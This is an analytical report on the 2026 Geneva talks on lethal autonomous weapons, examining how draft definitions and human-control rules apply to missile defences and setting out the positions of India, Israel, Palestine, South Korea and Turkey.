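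On the same reading, some attacks with offensive weapons would apparently fall outside the characterization, while the automatic missile shield stays inside. For example, an officer who has found a column of tanks can send a loitering munition against it at a chosen time and let the munition pick the tank. The column is a particular formation that people have identified, which is almost exactly the chair's example. Read this way, paragraph 25 distinguishes engagements by whether somebody knows what is about to be hit, rather than by whether they are defensive or offensive.

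This exception is in some tension with the rest of the paragraph, because it concerns how people use a weapon and the rest concerns what the weapon can do. A Patriot battery is still able to fire automatically on a day when its crew approves every shot. The sensible reading is that the battery belongs in the category and the approved shots do not, but the chair said only that the sentences should be read together and consistently.

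### Control, prohibitions and mission parameters

Falling within paragraph 25 does not make a weapon unlawful. This is probably one reason states with missile defences could accept such a broad characterization, since a competent air-defence force already does most of what the other paragraphs call for.

The December draft's prohibitions stayed close to existing law. They covered weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, attacks on civilians, and any use of a LAWS whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL". The phrase "in attack" includes defensive fire, because Additional Protocol I counts violence in defence as an attack. The draft would clearly permit using a battery in automatic mode over an empty sea, but it might prohibit this beside a busy airport unless the crew could keep the battery from firing at airliners.

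In August the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the elements they had and add rules that a future treaty would need, but it was disappointed by the outcome. According to its later account, summarised by 日本時事新聞, the group confirmed general principles of IHL but couldn't agree on what to prohibit or restrict. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final document. The ICRC still wants a future protocol to include this ban and its proposed ban on weapons that target people.

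The paragraphs on human control would give the owner more to do. The December draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it. Under the draft, states should keep each LAWS under a responsible chain of command. They should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects. They should also be able to switch the weapon off in time, or fit it with a way to destroy or disable itself.

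A missile battery's crew can apply these limits as settings. A commander might allow automatic fire only at objects flying faster than Mach 1 and below 100 metres, within 20 km of the ship, for half an hour, and with no more than 16 interceptors. Such orders would satisfy most of the December list and would be good practice even without it.

Another measure in the December draft limited LAWS to "a defined perimeter" and to military objects. The wording seems designed for fixed defences, but the draft set no maximum size for the perimeter, so the owner of a radar-hunting drone could define one of 10,000 square kilometres.

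According to 日本時事新聞, the adopted measures are similar. States are to operate LAWS under responsible human command and control, set suitable limits on scale, target types, duration and area, and make it possible to stop or neutralise the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much. The phrase "where feasible" helps the owners of close-in guns, since shells can't be recalled once fired. The text sets no numerical limit on duration, so the operators of a battery that guards a capital all year could claim that twelve months is suitable.

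The limit on changing mission parameters applies to changes the machine makes on its own. In December the rule was that a LAWS must not be able to modify its parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". By 4 September this had become paragraph 36D, and the chair had replaced words such as "substantially" with "material" throughout the text. He found the older terms too ambiguous, though it is not obvious that "material" is much clearer.

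A battery that reorders its targets because one missile is closer than another is working within its parameters. A battery that switches itself from semi-automatic to automatic when too many missiles arrive has changed its most important parameter, and would need a person's permission. A system that learns during a battle that slower objects can also be threats, and starts shooting at them, would need permission too. Existing air defences run mostly on fixed rules and don't do this, so the rule would restrain the next generation more than the present one, especially if designers want defences that adapt to new drones overnight.

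### What disappeared in the last week

In March 2026 several delegates already saw how the text might shrink. Pakistan's representative recalled the 2023 session, when tired delegations sat past one in the morning and ended up "deleting almost everything from the report". Belgium's representative wanted to protect the text by not requiring every delegation to endorse every word. Both remarks are in the United Nations transcript of 6 March.

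The December version asked states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, apart from small numbers kept for training and for developing countermeasures. On 3 September, In den Bosch announced that he had removed this paragraph, then number 34, because he could use neither "shall" nor "should". Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He said the paragraph might return in negotiations on a future instrument.

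Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia's delegate separately wished that the text had covered the transfer of such weapons and the risk of their diversion to others. The deletion makes little practical difference for missile shields, since the paragraph applied only to weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and an anti-missile gun clearly can. It matters more for exports of other systems, because an exporter would have had to ask whether its product was capable of lawful use before shipping it. The elements no longer include that requirement in those terms.

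The chair made smaller cuts the same day. He removed the reference to technology from December's statement that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used", on the ground that some rules concern specific weapons and have no bearing on others. He also weakened a requirement that states ensure an understanding of the weapon's use and effects. Understanding is hard to guarantee, he said, so the text now required only that people *can* understand them. A manual that explains a battery's automatic mode makes understanding possible, even if the crew has never read it.

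Delegates disagreed about how much the changes had weakened the text. On 3 September, Switzerland's delegate called the result a "minimum substantive basis" and warned against further dilution. The following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. As it applies to defensive systems, paragraph 25 kept its breadth during the week in which other paragraphs were cut back.

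### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and endorsed the elements, which gives the characterization somewhat more standing than a group of experts could. They also extended the GGE's work by two years but did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

The proposals before them had been far apart, as the summary in 日本時事新聞 makes clear:

| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
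|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument, "without prejudging its nature" | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 a year |

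In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued that states could update a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states that wanted a protocol answered, in effect, that ten years of discussion was enough and that negotiators could settle the remaining points during the negotiations.

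The new mandate is a compromise. The previous one, from 2023, was only for elements of an instrument. The new one is for the instrument itself, but it does not contain the word "negotiate". The group will consider how existing IHL applies to LAWS, which measures would help states implement it, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. It will then recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

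The conference's final document does not name the states that blocked a stronger mandate. JURIST blames American and Russian opposition, which fits what both governments had said beforehand. Russia's delegate told the September planning meeting that there were no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, and that the group should remain a forum for discussion. Turkey also resisted, saying that month that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

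*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count halfway through the conference. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity but saw the large majority in favour of negotiations as a strong signal. Because the conference works by consensus, that majority could not open negotiations on its own. The parties could not even adopt the conference's own agenda and rules of procedure.

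The group will next meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the parties at their meeting on 10–12 November. It has to agree on its 2028 report by consensus, so any one state can block a recommendation for a protocol. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it. As of May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers, which no army had fielded when states banned them. It will be harder to persuade states to accept limits on missile defences they already rely on. The group recommended its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a delegation can ask again for an exemption in March.

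## How India and Israel define autonomous weapons

India and Israel have spent much of the Geneva talks trying to narrow the definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and neither has relied on the word "defensive". A definition that covers only weapons that kill people without human supervision would exclude a missile shield without a special exemption.

### India's five tests

India explained its position to the GGE in March 2025 and wrote it down in a working paper two months later. India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) sets five conditions across its principles and definitions, and any new rule would apply only to weapons that meet all five.

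Suppose an army has guarded a city with the same missile-defence battery for ten years, and tonight the battery is in automatic mode. Its radar detects incoming ballistic missiles, its computer picks which ones to engage, and the battery launches interceptors unless one of three soldiers at the screen stops it.

India counts a weapon as lethal only if its designers built it to be able to have a lethal effect and someone then uses it in a way that has one, according to India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025). A missile-defence battery falls outside this definition because its designers built it to hit missiles, which have no crew. The answer is less clear if the army also uses the battery against piloted aircraft, because its design is then lethal but its use is lethal only when it kills somebody. In August 2026, Norway's delegate objected to this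 kind of test because nobody could tell whether a weapon was a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) until after it had fired, according to the United Nations transcript.

India's definition also requires full autonomy, meaning that no human is in the loop while the weapon identifies, selects and engages a target. India's delegate added in March that a weapon falls outside the definition if a human is in or on the loop for even one of these functions. The three soldiers are on the loop, so this requirement also excludes the battery, and it would do so even if they supervised only the identification. The test is generous to the weapon's owner, because a supervised weapon can still engage in error, as a Patriot battery did in 2003 when it launched at a missile that did not exist while its crew was on the loop.

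The wording India suggested for the rolling text that day is broader than its explanation. It would cover weapons that identify, select and engage a target with lethal effect "without human intervention". A soldier who watches a launch and does nothing has not intervened, so this wording alone would not exclude the battery. The exclusion depends on India's view that having a human on the loop is enough, which the suggested sentence did not include.

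The May paper would exclude weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop. The battery has been in service for ten years and has three supervisors, so it is excluded for a third time. Because the autonomy test already excludes every supervised weapon, old or new, this test mainly reassures armed forces that nobody will revisit the status of their existing weapons.

India's definition also excludes uncrewed vehicles. In March, India gave drones and remotely piloted vehicles as examples of systems that are not autonomous enough to meet the threshold, which suggests that it had in mind machines that only fly or drive themselves. The May paper drops this explanation and excludes uncrewed vehicles outright. This exclusion doesn't affect a battery with its crew in a cabin, but read literally, it would cover a drone that hunts people by itself, leaving that drone outside the definition.

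India wants the rules to cover only LAWS "designed for use against humans". It argues that the legal and ethical questions come mainly from handing life-and-death decisions to machines, and from what this does to human dignity. A battery that shoots at missiles makes no such decision, at least when it identifies its targets correctly.

If the army removed the three soldiers, the battery would become fully autonomous, but it would still fall outside India's definition because of what it shoots at. The table compares it with two weapons aimed at people.

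| India's test | Supervised battery | Battery with nobody watching | Drone that hunts people, out of contact | Border gun with nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal by design and use | Out | Out | In | In |
| No human in or on the loop | Out | In | In | In |
| Not already in use under supervision | Out | In | In | In |
| Not an uncrewed vehicle | In | In | Out, read literally | In |
| Designed for use against humans | Out | Out | In | In |

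Only the border gun passes every test. Many treaty supporters would ban that gun outright, also citing human dignity. At the last GGE session, Sri Lanka's delegate called for an unconditional ban on such weapons to prevent "digital dehumanization", and the Holy See asked for a similar ban. India uses the dignity argument to decide which weapons the rules should cover, but would still allow states to use some of those weapons.

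### What India would restrict

India supports a ban on using fully autonomous LAWS "which cannot be used in compliance with IHL". Using such a weapon would already break the law, so the ban restates an existing duty. The border gun might fall outside the ban if its owner could show that no civilian can enter the fenced strip of land it guards.

For "all other LAWS", India wants regulations on use, which each government would apply in line with its own policies. It is hard to say which weapons these are. In March, India's delegate described them as weapons with "elements or characteristics of autonomy", which sounds like supervised weapons, but India's own tests exclude those. That leaves a very small class of fully autonomous weapons that are built to kill people but that a commander can still use lawfully.

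India would leave fail-safes, automatic deactivation, testing and operator training to voluntary good practice. It also asked the chair to write "states are encouraged to" instead of "should" in the section on reducing risks. India also proposed replacing "civilians" with "non-combatants" in the prohibitions, because civilians sometimes take part in modern fighting. Under existing law, civilians already lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Changing the term would have led to disputes about who else had lost protection.

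India wants to regulate how armies use these weapons, but not how they are developed. Its delegate argued in March that IHL governs the conduct of armed conflict, and that applying it to design would create legal uncertainty, stigmatise technology and hold back research. But the delegate accepted that existing international law applies throughout a weapon's life, and that a treaty can restrict development if it does so specifically. The GGE was drafting elements for an instrument that could include such restrictions, so India's legal argument doesn't settle whether it should.

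India's economic argument is stronger. In August 2026, India pointed out that the characterization mentions "technological components", most of which have more civilian uses than military ones. A camera that recognises vehicles, for example, can be used in a car park barrier or a loitering munition. India said that many countries in the global South shared its concern, and asked for a new paragraph based on the 2019 guiding principle that CCW measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. The chair said that the guiding principles remained valid but did not promise to add the paragraph.

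Regulating only use is not enough, because engineers make many of the important decisions during development. For example, whether an air-defence battery can tell an airliner from a missile depends on its radar, its software and how thoroughly both were tested. A commander can keep a bad system switched off but cannot repair it during an attack. India's list of voluntary measures suggests that its government recognises this, since the list includes testing and built-in fail-safes, which are part of development.

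### Human judgement and human control

In March 2025 India asked the chair to delete "human control" throughout the rolling text and keep "human judgement". It said that delegations had not agreed on control and that software can exercise control too. India considers judgement the broader term because it requires human thought, and says it already includes command, control and oversight.

This has some merit, because a circuit that shuts down a battery when its radar fails is a form of control that no human operates. India also admitted that both terms are subjective and that it was unclear how to quantify either. But a government's promise of judgement is harder to verify, because an inspector can check whether a crew has a working abort switch but has no comparable way to check whether a commander thought hard enough before turning the battery on.

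The chair's rolling text already referred to "context-appropriate" human control and judgement in March, and he kept the two terms together in September. India (2025) responded on 2 September that the group had agreed to "human judgement" in 2019 and to "control" in 2023, but separately, and that combining them might mislead. India was not entirely opposed, but it wanted the group to work out which factors determine the context, such as the complexity of the surroundings, the type of mission and the characteristics of the target.

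India also said it did not take the phrase to imply continuous human involvement while the weapon operates. It thought decisions made during design, programming and mission planning should be able to satisfy the requirement. For the battery, this could mean that the engineer who wrote the target profile and the officer who approved tonight's orders have together supplied all the necessary judgement, and that the three soldiers are useful but not required.

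India also supported paragraph 25's distinction, under which a weapon is still a LAWS if a person gives it a set of potential targets, but not if the person chooses the specific targets. Together, these positions have the odd consequence that programming a target profile doesn't exempt a weapon from the rules but can largely satisfy them. A state could comply by doing only what it already did when it built the weapon.

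India became more flexible as the talks neared their end. On 31 August 2026 it welcomed the pairing of judgement and control, which it had wanted to separate in March 2025. It still insisted on adding "with lethal force" to the opening sentence of the characterization, and in exchange offered to drop subparagraph B, which keeps weapons in the category even when they only damage objects. That trade would have helped the owners of missile defences. In September, after the group had adopted its report, India called the agreed elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation", according to the United Nations transcript of the planning meeting for the Review Conference. It asked for enough time to keep deliberating and a chance to compare how states apply the elements at home.

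### Israel on existing law

Israel has not published tests as detailed as India's. Its main claim, made in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, is that IHL applies fully to LAWS and provides a sufficient framework for any future use of them in armed conflict. Israel added that such weapons may serve both military necessity and humanitarian aims, and that armed forces can use them to uphold the law.

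The submission gives no example of these benefits. Israel did not mention missile defence, the obvious example, since an interceptor that stops a rocket above a town saves civilians and serves a military purpose. Nor did it ask for an exemption for defensive weapons. These omissions may be deliberate, because a state that asks for an exemption concedes that its weapons would otherwise belong in the category and invites questions about those it left off the list.

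Israel objected to judging a weapon's legality by its capabilities without considering where its owner intends to use it and how much a human contributes. This objection is persuasive for the battery, whose risks depend on what else is flying nearby. Under it, though, no general rule about capability could ever establish that a use is unlawful, and Israel would let the state concerned assess each use.

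Israel's submission is blunter about human control than anything India has said. In it, Israel states that no requirement in international law refers to "human control" over weapons, and that control is not an end in itself, although it may help a state meet its duties. Israel also treats predictability, reliability and foreseeability as useful concepts rather than rules. The main treaties on the conduct of war do not use the phrase "human control", but the ICRC argues that commanders cannot carry out their duties under those treaties unless they can limit a weapon's effects, and that these duties therefore require some control.

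Israel's 2025 submission covers military AI in general, including software that does not fire weapons. It lists principles that Israel considered widely shared, including that states should operate AI "within a responsible chain of human command and control". This principle is consistent with the 2024 submission if "control" means an officer's authority over subordinates and equipment. The battery would then be under control because somebody commands it, even during the minutes when it fires by itself.

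### Homing missiles and independent weapons

Israel's statements to the GGE show more clearly which weapons it wants to keep out of the definition. In March 2025 its delegate asked that a weapon count as a LAWS only if it performs all three critical functions, according to the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), another unofficial machine-made transcript. The delegate argued that if identifying and engaging a target were enough, the definition would cover ordinary homing missiles. A person launches such a missile towards a specific target, and its seeker then finds the target by its signal. Armies have used these missiles for decades, and Israel said they raise no real issue of autonomy.

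The homing missile is a good example of a weapon outside Israel's definition, because the pilot who launches it has already selected the ship or aircraft it will hit. A missile-defence battery in automatic mode selects its own targets, so it performs all three functions and is still a LAWS under Israel's test.

Israel also wanted the text to say that the weapon can "independently" identify and select its targets, to separate LAWS from automated weapons such as precision-guided munitions. This could have mattered much more for missile defences, because most of them follow fixed rules and an owner could argue that they are automated rather than independent. The December 2025 characterization does not include the word "independently".

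The chair's draft described LAWS as weapons combined with "functionally integrated" technology. In August 2026 Israel also suggested "integral technological components" instead, because it feared that the draft wording would cover outside sources of information that a weapon relies on but that are not part of it. A modern air-defence battery, for example, may receive warnings from satellites and from radars hundreds of kilometres away, and it would be strange to call all of them one weapon.

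But if the definition is too strict about components, an owner can avoid it by housing them separately. Brazil's delegate pointed out in March 2025 that some close-in guns depend on the ship's own radar and can still work as autonomous weapons. If the radar did not count as part of the gun, the owner could say that the gun does not identify targets. Israel was willing to consider an American compromise based on whether the components' integrated functions enable the system to find and engage its target. That definition would cover the guns Brazil described, wherever the radar is mounted.

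### The argument over "designed to"

Israel's best-known proposal was to replace "can" with "is designed to" in the characterization. In March 2025, India had supported Israel, China and Singapore in wanting to include design, which it called an "essential" element. By August 2026, India still preferred "designed to" but said the wording was "not a red line".

Israel explained why the definition should refer to design on 31 August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. It said that definitions of weapons usually do so because design reflects a weapon's intended use, which is crucial when a state defines or reviews a weapon. It added that states had already agreed to such language in the CCW's protocols, and that familiar terms are easier to apply.

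The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, which covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people, is an awkward precedent. White phosphorus shells can do both, but armies that buy them to make smoke can say that fire is not their primary purpose. The chair was hesitant about borrowing from the protocol. India answered that the word "primarily" had caused the disputes and that nobody was proposing to use it here.

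India's distinction is sound, but it weakens the argument that the words "designed to" keep missile shields outside the definition. Without "primarily", the definition also covers a weapon's secondary functions. If engineers gave a battery an automatic mode so that it could find, choose and engage missiles by itself, they designed it to do so, even if the army hopes to use the mode for ten minutes a year. Israel's wording would more plausibly exclude a weapon that acquires the ability some other way, such as through a software fault or an improvised change in the field.

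Opponents of the change worried about how a designer's intent would be proved. Switzerland's delegate said it would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. Norway's delegate called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove", and Ireland's delegate thought the wording would open another loophole, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session. Foreign governments rarely see design documents, but they can sometimes watch a weapon being tested or recover its wreckage, which tells them more about what it can do than about what its designers intended.

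Norway also objected that design language would limit LAWS to weapons aimed at people. China's proposal to describe LAWS as designed to kill people would do that, but Israel's "designed to" would not by itself, because it applies to the three functions and leaves the target open. Israel separately wanted to add "with lethal force", and the combined effect of its two changes depends on what "lethal" means. The United States had proposed in March 2025 that lethal force is force capable of causing death, which would include nearly every interceptor. India's definition also requires a lethal use, so it would exclude a battery that hits only missiles.

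Israel called the agreed report a significant milestone at the September planning meeting, after the group had left design out of the characterization. Israel stressed that the report did not prejudge the nature of the elements, and did not raise design again in that statement.

### Too little to regulate, or too much

Critics say these proposals leave almost nothing to regulate. In *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*, a report for the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, Varella (2025) considered rules that would cover only anti-personnel weapons that perform all three functions alone. She predicted "a massive regulatory gap" in which states might use most autonomous weapons without any specific rules. The table above supports her, and India's tests come closest to the position she describes. They would exclude an autonomous weapon that destroys cars, bridges or power stations,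 even though there may be people in the cars.

Austria raised a related problem in March 2025. If only lethal autonomous weapons had their own rules, an autonomous weapon designed to injure or maim would fall under different rules, even though IHL also protects civilians from injury. Austria's delegate also noticed that many more states than before were insisting on lethality as part of the definition. The delegate suspected that they had particular weapons in mind, some of them "very dear to some states", and asked them to say which. Israel's homing missiles were one of the few concrete examples anyone had given that afternoon.

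Part of the disagreement came from the word "identify". The ICRC uses it to mean drawing up a target profile, and "select" to mean matching a particular object to that profile. People always write the profile, so under this meaning, a definition requiring the machine to perform every function would exclude practically every weapon. Brazil feared that it would exclude almost all loitering munitions because a human had played some perfunctory part in identification. The United States used "identify" to mean a machine perceiving an object as a possible target, which would keep many loitering munitions within the definition. Norway eventually accepted the requirement for all three functions, which it called a big concession, because under the revised text, setting a target's parameters does not take a weapon out of the category.

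India and Israel can reply that a definition may also be too broad. India told the GGE in August 2026 that a narrow characterization might have loopholes but an expansive one would shift attention away from the systems that states most want to regulate. China worried that the draft might cover ordinary missiles. If a treaty treated a homing missile, a ship's close-in gun and a drone that hunts people alike, armed forces would ignore it or give up weapons that protect civilians.

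Norway answered that including close-in guns does no harm, since they "simply do not raise particular concerns" about human judgement and control. The characterization only determines which weapons the group is discussing, and prohibitions and restrictions come later. Austria thought negotiators should begin with a broad description, then write the rules, and consider exceptions last. Italy had likewise supported leaving out a list of exempt systems, such as certain automatic self-defence systems, because no list would be complete or stay up to date.

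This is a good answer if the later rules are sensible, but a state with a missile shield has to decide on the definition before seeing them. The consensus rule makes it hard to change the definition later in either direction, although Norway believes narrowing it will be easier than widening it. A state that accepts a definition covering its missile batteries will need every other party's agreement to exclude them later, including that of the adversaries the batteries are meant to defend against. India and Israel therefore have a reason to argue about scope early, even though the text does not yet forbid anything they own. States that fear autonomous attack have the same reason, because they would need India's and Israel's consent to bring an excluded weapon back in.

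### Palestine's challenge over Gaza

Palestine, also a party to the CCW, has accused the other parties of discussing autonomous weapons in theory while avoiding a real case. In a working paper for their November 2024 meeting, the State of Palestine (2024) wrote that Israel was using AI and autonomous weapons against Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, and had begun to export such systems. It asked for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons designed to target humans, an immediate moratorium on developing them, and an arms embargo on Israel.

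Most of the systems it named are not autonomous weapons. Gospel and Lavender are software; Gospel recommends targets such as buildings and Lavender flags people as suspected militants, but neither fires anything. Red Wolf and Blue Wolf are facial recognition systems, which the paper describes as tools of surveillance and restricted movement. Palestine blamed Gospel and Lavender for most of the civilian deaths in Gaza. Even if that is correct, it concerns how Israel chose its targets, not weapons that engaged them without a human decision.

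The paper also relays a British surgeon's account of children who said that quadcopters had come down after a bombing and shot them. The account does not establish whether a person decided to fire or the quadcopters fired autonomously. Elsewhere the paper describes Israeli quadcopters as remote-controlled, which suggests a human operator.

Campaigners for a treaty draw a similar distinction. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites Ukraine as one place where armed forces are deploying autonomous weapons. It mentions Gaza separately, under "military AI more broadly", which it says reports have linked to serious harm to civilians.

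The distinction between autonomous weapons and software that advises people whom to attack matters for the law, but it doesn't resolve Palestine's complaint. Under paragraph 25, a strike falls outside the characterization of autonomous weapons when an officer picks a person from Lavender's list and sends a missile at them, because a human has determined the specific target. But if the officer barely looks at the name before approving it, the software has in practice selected the target. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover this case, though a rule requiring real human judgement might if it also applied to advisory software.

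Israel came closest to answering in the GGE in August 2026, when its delegate said that a weapon is not a LAWS if a human exercises judgement and selects the target. This would put Gospel and Lavender outside the group's scope, but the delegate was discussing the wording of paragraph 25 and did not mention either system or reply to Palestine.

Israel's 2025 submission on military AI is more relevant because its principles are not limited to weapons that select their own targets. Israel asked for a "non-politicized" discussion and wrote that personnel should take appropriate care with military AI. It also wanted senior officials to oversee any "high-consequence applications". Software that recommends people for attack would surely qualify, but Israel did not mention Gaza or name any system to which it applies these principles.

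## What South Korea and Turkey accept and refuse in Geneva

While India and Israel argued mainly about which weapons count as autonomous, South Korea and Turkey have focused more on what the rules would require of those weapons. South Korea wants a short list of bans and no fixed requirement for human involvement. Turkey joined the consensus on the September 2026 text, but first put on record a list of interpretations under which the text changes very little.

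### South Korea's short list of bans

South Korea's reply to the UN Secretary-General's 2024 request for governments' views on LAWS, in the UN's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), supports a ban on LAWS that "by their nature" cannot be used in accordance with IHL. Its examples are weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate. South Korea wanted states to regulate all other LAWS and left the details to further discussion.

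Diplomats call this combination of bans and regulations the two-tier approach. South Korea considered the approach's inclusion in the GGE's 2023 report a milestone. It also referred readers to a joint working paper from 2023 for its "basic position". In 2022 and 2023, South Korea sponsored draft articles and good practices with the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and others.

The scope of South Korea's ban depends on the words "by their nature". It would probably not cover the missile battery, the border gun or the radar-hunting drone described earlier, because each has some lawful use. The drone, for example, can search a desert that contains nothing but military radars. The gun might fall outside the ban in the same way that it might fall outside India's similar one. If the gun then killed a farmer, the strike might well be unlawful, but the ban would not have prevented the gun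 from being deployed on the border.

South Korea therefore does not need a special exemption for missile defences. The UN summary of the replies reports that several other states, which it does not name, wanted to exclude certain air and missile defences from the category. They argued that these systems are defensive, that their algorithms are deterministic rather than probabilistic, and that armed forces had used them for decades without legal controversy.

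A deterministic program always gives the same answer to the same input, which makes it easier to test than a program that estimates the most likely answer. But it can also repeat the same mistake every time. If its rule is that anything descending steeply at high speed is a missile, the battery will classify a friendly jet descending that way as a missile too. The exemption would also favour old software over new, even if the new software were better at recognising airliners.

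### Human involvement, case by case

South Korea says in its reply that a degree of human involvement is "not necessarily a requirement" for complying with IHL. Whether it is required would depend on the case, and South Korea considers distinction, proportionality and precaution the central tests.

This could mean only that nobody has to approve each shot, which most owners of missile defences would accept. It could also mean that some weapons need no human involvement after activation, or even that a government need not show that anyone was involved in a particular strike. South Korea did not specify. Its reply also lists measures to reduce risk, including training, safeguards such as data protection, and a responsible chain of human command and control over a weapon's whole life cycle. Such a chain of command is a form of human involvement, but South Korea seems to regard it as a precaution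 that states should adopt rather than an IHL requirement for every weapon.

Moldova took nearly the opposite view in the same collection of replies. It argued that states and individuals are obliged not to transfer the authority to use lethal force to a machine, so that a human judges each case. Applied strictly, this would rule out the automatic mode of every missile battery that can hit a piloted aircraft. Even Russia, which opposes new restrictions, called human control over LAWS an important limitation.

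There is a reasonable argument for South Korea's position. Requiring a human to take part does not guarantee that they contribute anything useful, as the experience of Patriot crews in 2003 showed. A tired operator who approves every track adds little besides delay. If a well-tested gun on an empty sea fires only at supersonic objects five metres above the water, the person who decided where and when to switch it on has probably done most of what the law requires.

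But that person is still involved, and it is hard to think of a lawful attack in which nobody is, since somebody has to decide that the sea is empty. A case-by-case standard also leaves the owner to judge its own use of the weapon, usually with information that nobody else has. This matters more for a weapon that searches a town for vehicles than for a gun that shoots at missiles, but South Korea's sentence applies to both.

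### South Korea and the Geneva forum

South Korea's papers for the annual meetings of CCW parties are mostly about keeping the talks in Geneva. The Republic of Korea's *Working Paper* (2024) calls the GGE the most appropriate forum for developing rules on LAWS and praises the chair's rolling text as "highly valuable and constructive". South Korea also supported explaining the group's work to states outside the convention and asked other parties to pay their dues in full and on time.

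The Republic of Korea's *Working paper* (2025) has a more anxious tone. South Korea regretted that the parties had cut that year's meeting to a single day, and urged them to fulfil the GGE's mandate "rather than hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". It did not say whose conclusion it meant, but it was probably thinking of the 42 states that had said two months earlier that the text was ready for negotiations.

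Both papers describe the convention as balancing security with humanitarian concerns, and neither mentions missile defence. A state that depends on missile defence could still find the convention attractive, because a majority there cannot outvote it on how much human control a battery needs.

South Korea and Turkey, like India and Israel, did not join the statement that Brazil delivered on 31 August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. Brazil spoke for 39 parties that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. France, Germany, Italy, Norway and Greece were among the 39, so having a modern arms industry or being Turkey's ally in NATO does not prevent a state from wanting negotiations.

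Three days later, South Korea was one of the first delegations to welcome the chair's revised report. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the group was "actually there", not just almost there, and that South Korea was generally ready to accept the text as it stood. South Korea would have preferred some points to be handled differently, but the delegate did not list them and said other delegations should propose only truly critical changes.

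This was generous, since the chair was still working on the characterization and on the package of paragraphs that included human control. It is also slightly at odds with South Korea's 2024 reply. The adopted elements require control and human judgement, as the chair told the planning meeting that month. South Korea may have changed its position, or it may think that some contexts require very little of either. The text allows both readings, which is presumably why South Korea could accept it so quickly.

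### Turkey and the word "must"

Turkey was more critical of the draft. On 31 August its delegate complained that the text had moved from describing what states agreed on towards prescribing what they had to do. "Should" had become "must" in several paragraphs and "shall" in one. Turkey asked for a clause stating that the elements do not create, alter or expand any state's rights and obligations under international law.

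The chair replied that the group was not making a legally binding instrument, and that where the text referred to existing law, it often contained the word "applicable". French and Portuguese delegates made similar points later in the week. Turkey had already argued that if everyone agreed on this, there could be no harm in writing it down, and that doing so would spare the meeting some long national statements.

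In a long national statement on 4 September, Turkey's delegate read most of the proposed clause into the record as the understanding on which Turkey would join the consensus, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey also relied on two qualifiers in the report's recommendations, which state that the elements do not prejudge the nature of an instrument or the result of future discussions. It had insisted on both in August.

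Turkey's next reservation was about the word "must". Its delegate named six paragraphs, not as a complete list, and said that they apply to each state only as far as its existing obligations go. The delegate noted that Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I. In August, Turkey had objected that the paragraph on legal reviews borrowed its language from Article 36 of that treaty. The chair then reworded several paragraphs to allow for states' differing obligations, so the objection had some effect.

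The reservation also guards against Turkey gradually becoming bound through customary law, which requires that states consistently act in a certain way and believe the law obliges them to do so (*opinio juris*). What governments say in meetings can count as evidence of that belief. If Turkey had silently accepted a page of "must" clauses, a lawyer could have cited its acceptance years later as a sign that it thought itself bound.

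Turkey therefore said that joining the consensus did not mean it recognised the clauses as settled customary law. It accepted the text as a "technical reference". This statement cannot release Turkey from existing customary rules, such as the ban on directing attacks at civilians. In August, Turkey had said only that most of the obligations under discussion fell short of the threshold, without saying which ones met it.

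Turkey had also objected to a reference to "international law" in place of IHL. The difference matters most off the battlefield. When police shoot at people crossing a border in peacetime, for example, human rights law applies, and it gives them much less freedom to kill than IHL gives soldiers. According to the United Nations transcript of the planning meeting, the chair later described the control requirement as a way to comply with international law "applicable in armed conflict". This wording is narrower than the wording Turkey had opposed, though it may still cover more than IHL.

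### Self-protection and navigation

Turkey came closest to invoking defence openly when it discussed machines that lose contact with their operators. In August its delegate objected to the chair removing the words "while active in an operational context" from one of the measures on control. The delegate feared that a requirement meant for operations would now cover a weapon's entire life. This could affect systems that need limited autonomy to finish a mission, or to "defend themselves", when an enemy jams their communications or attacks their software.

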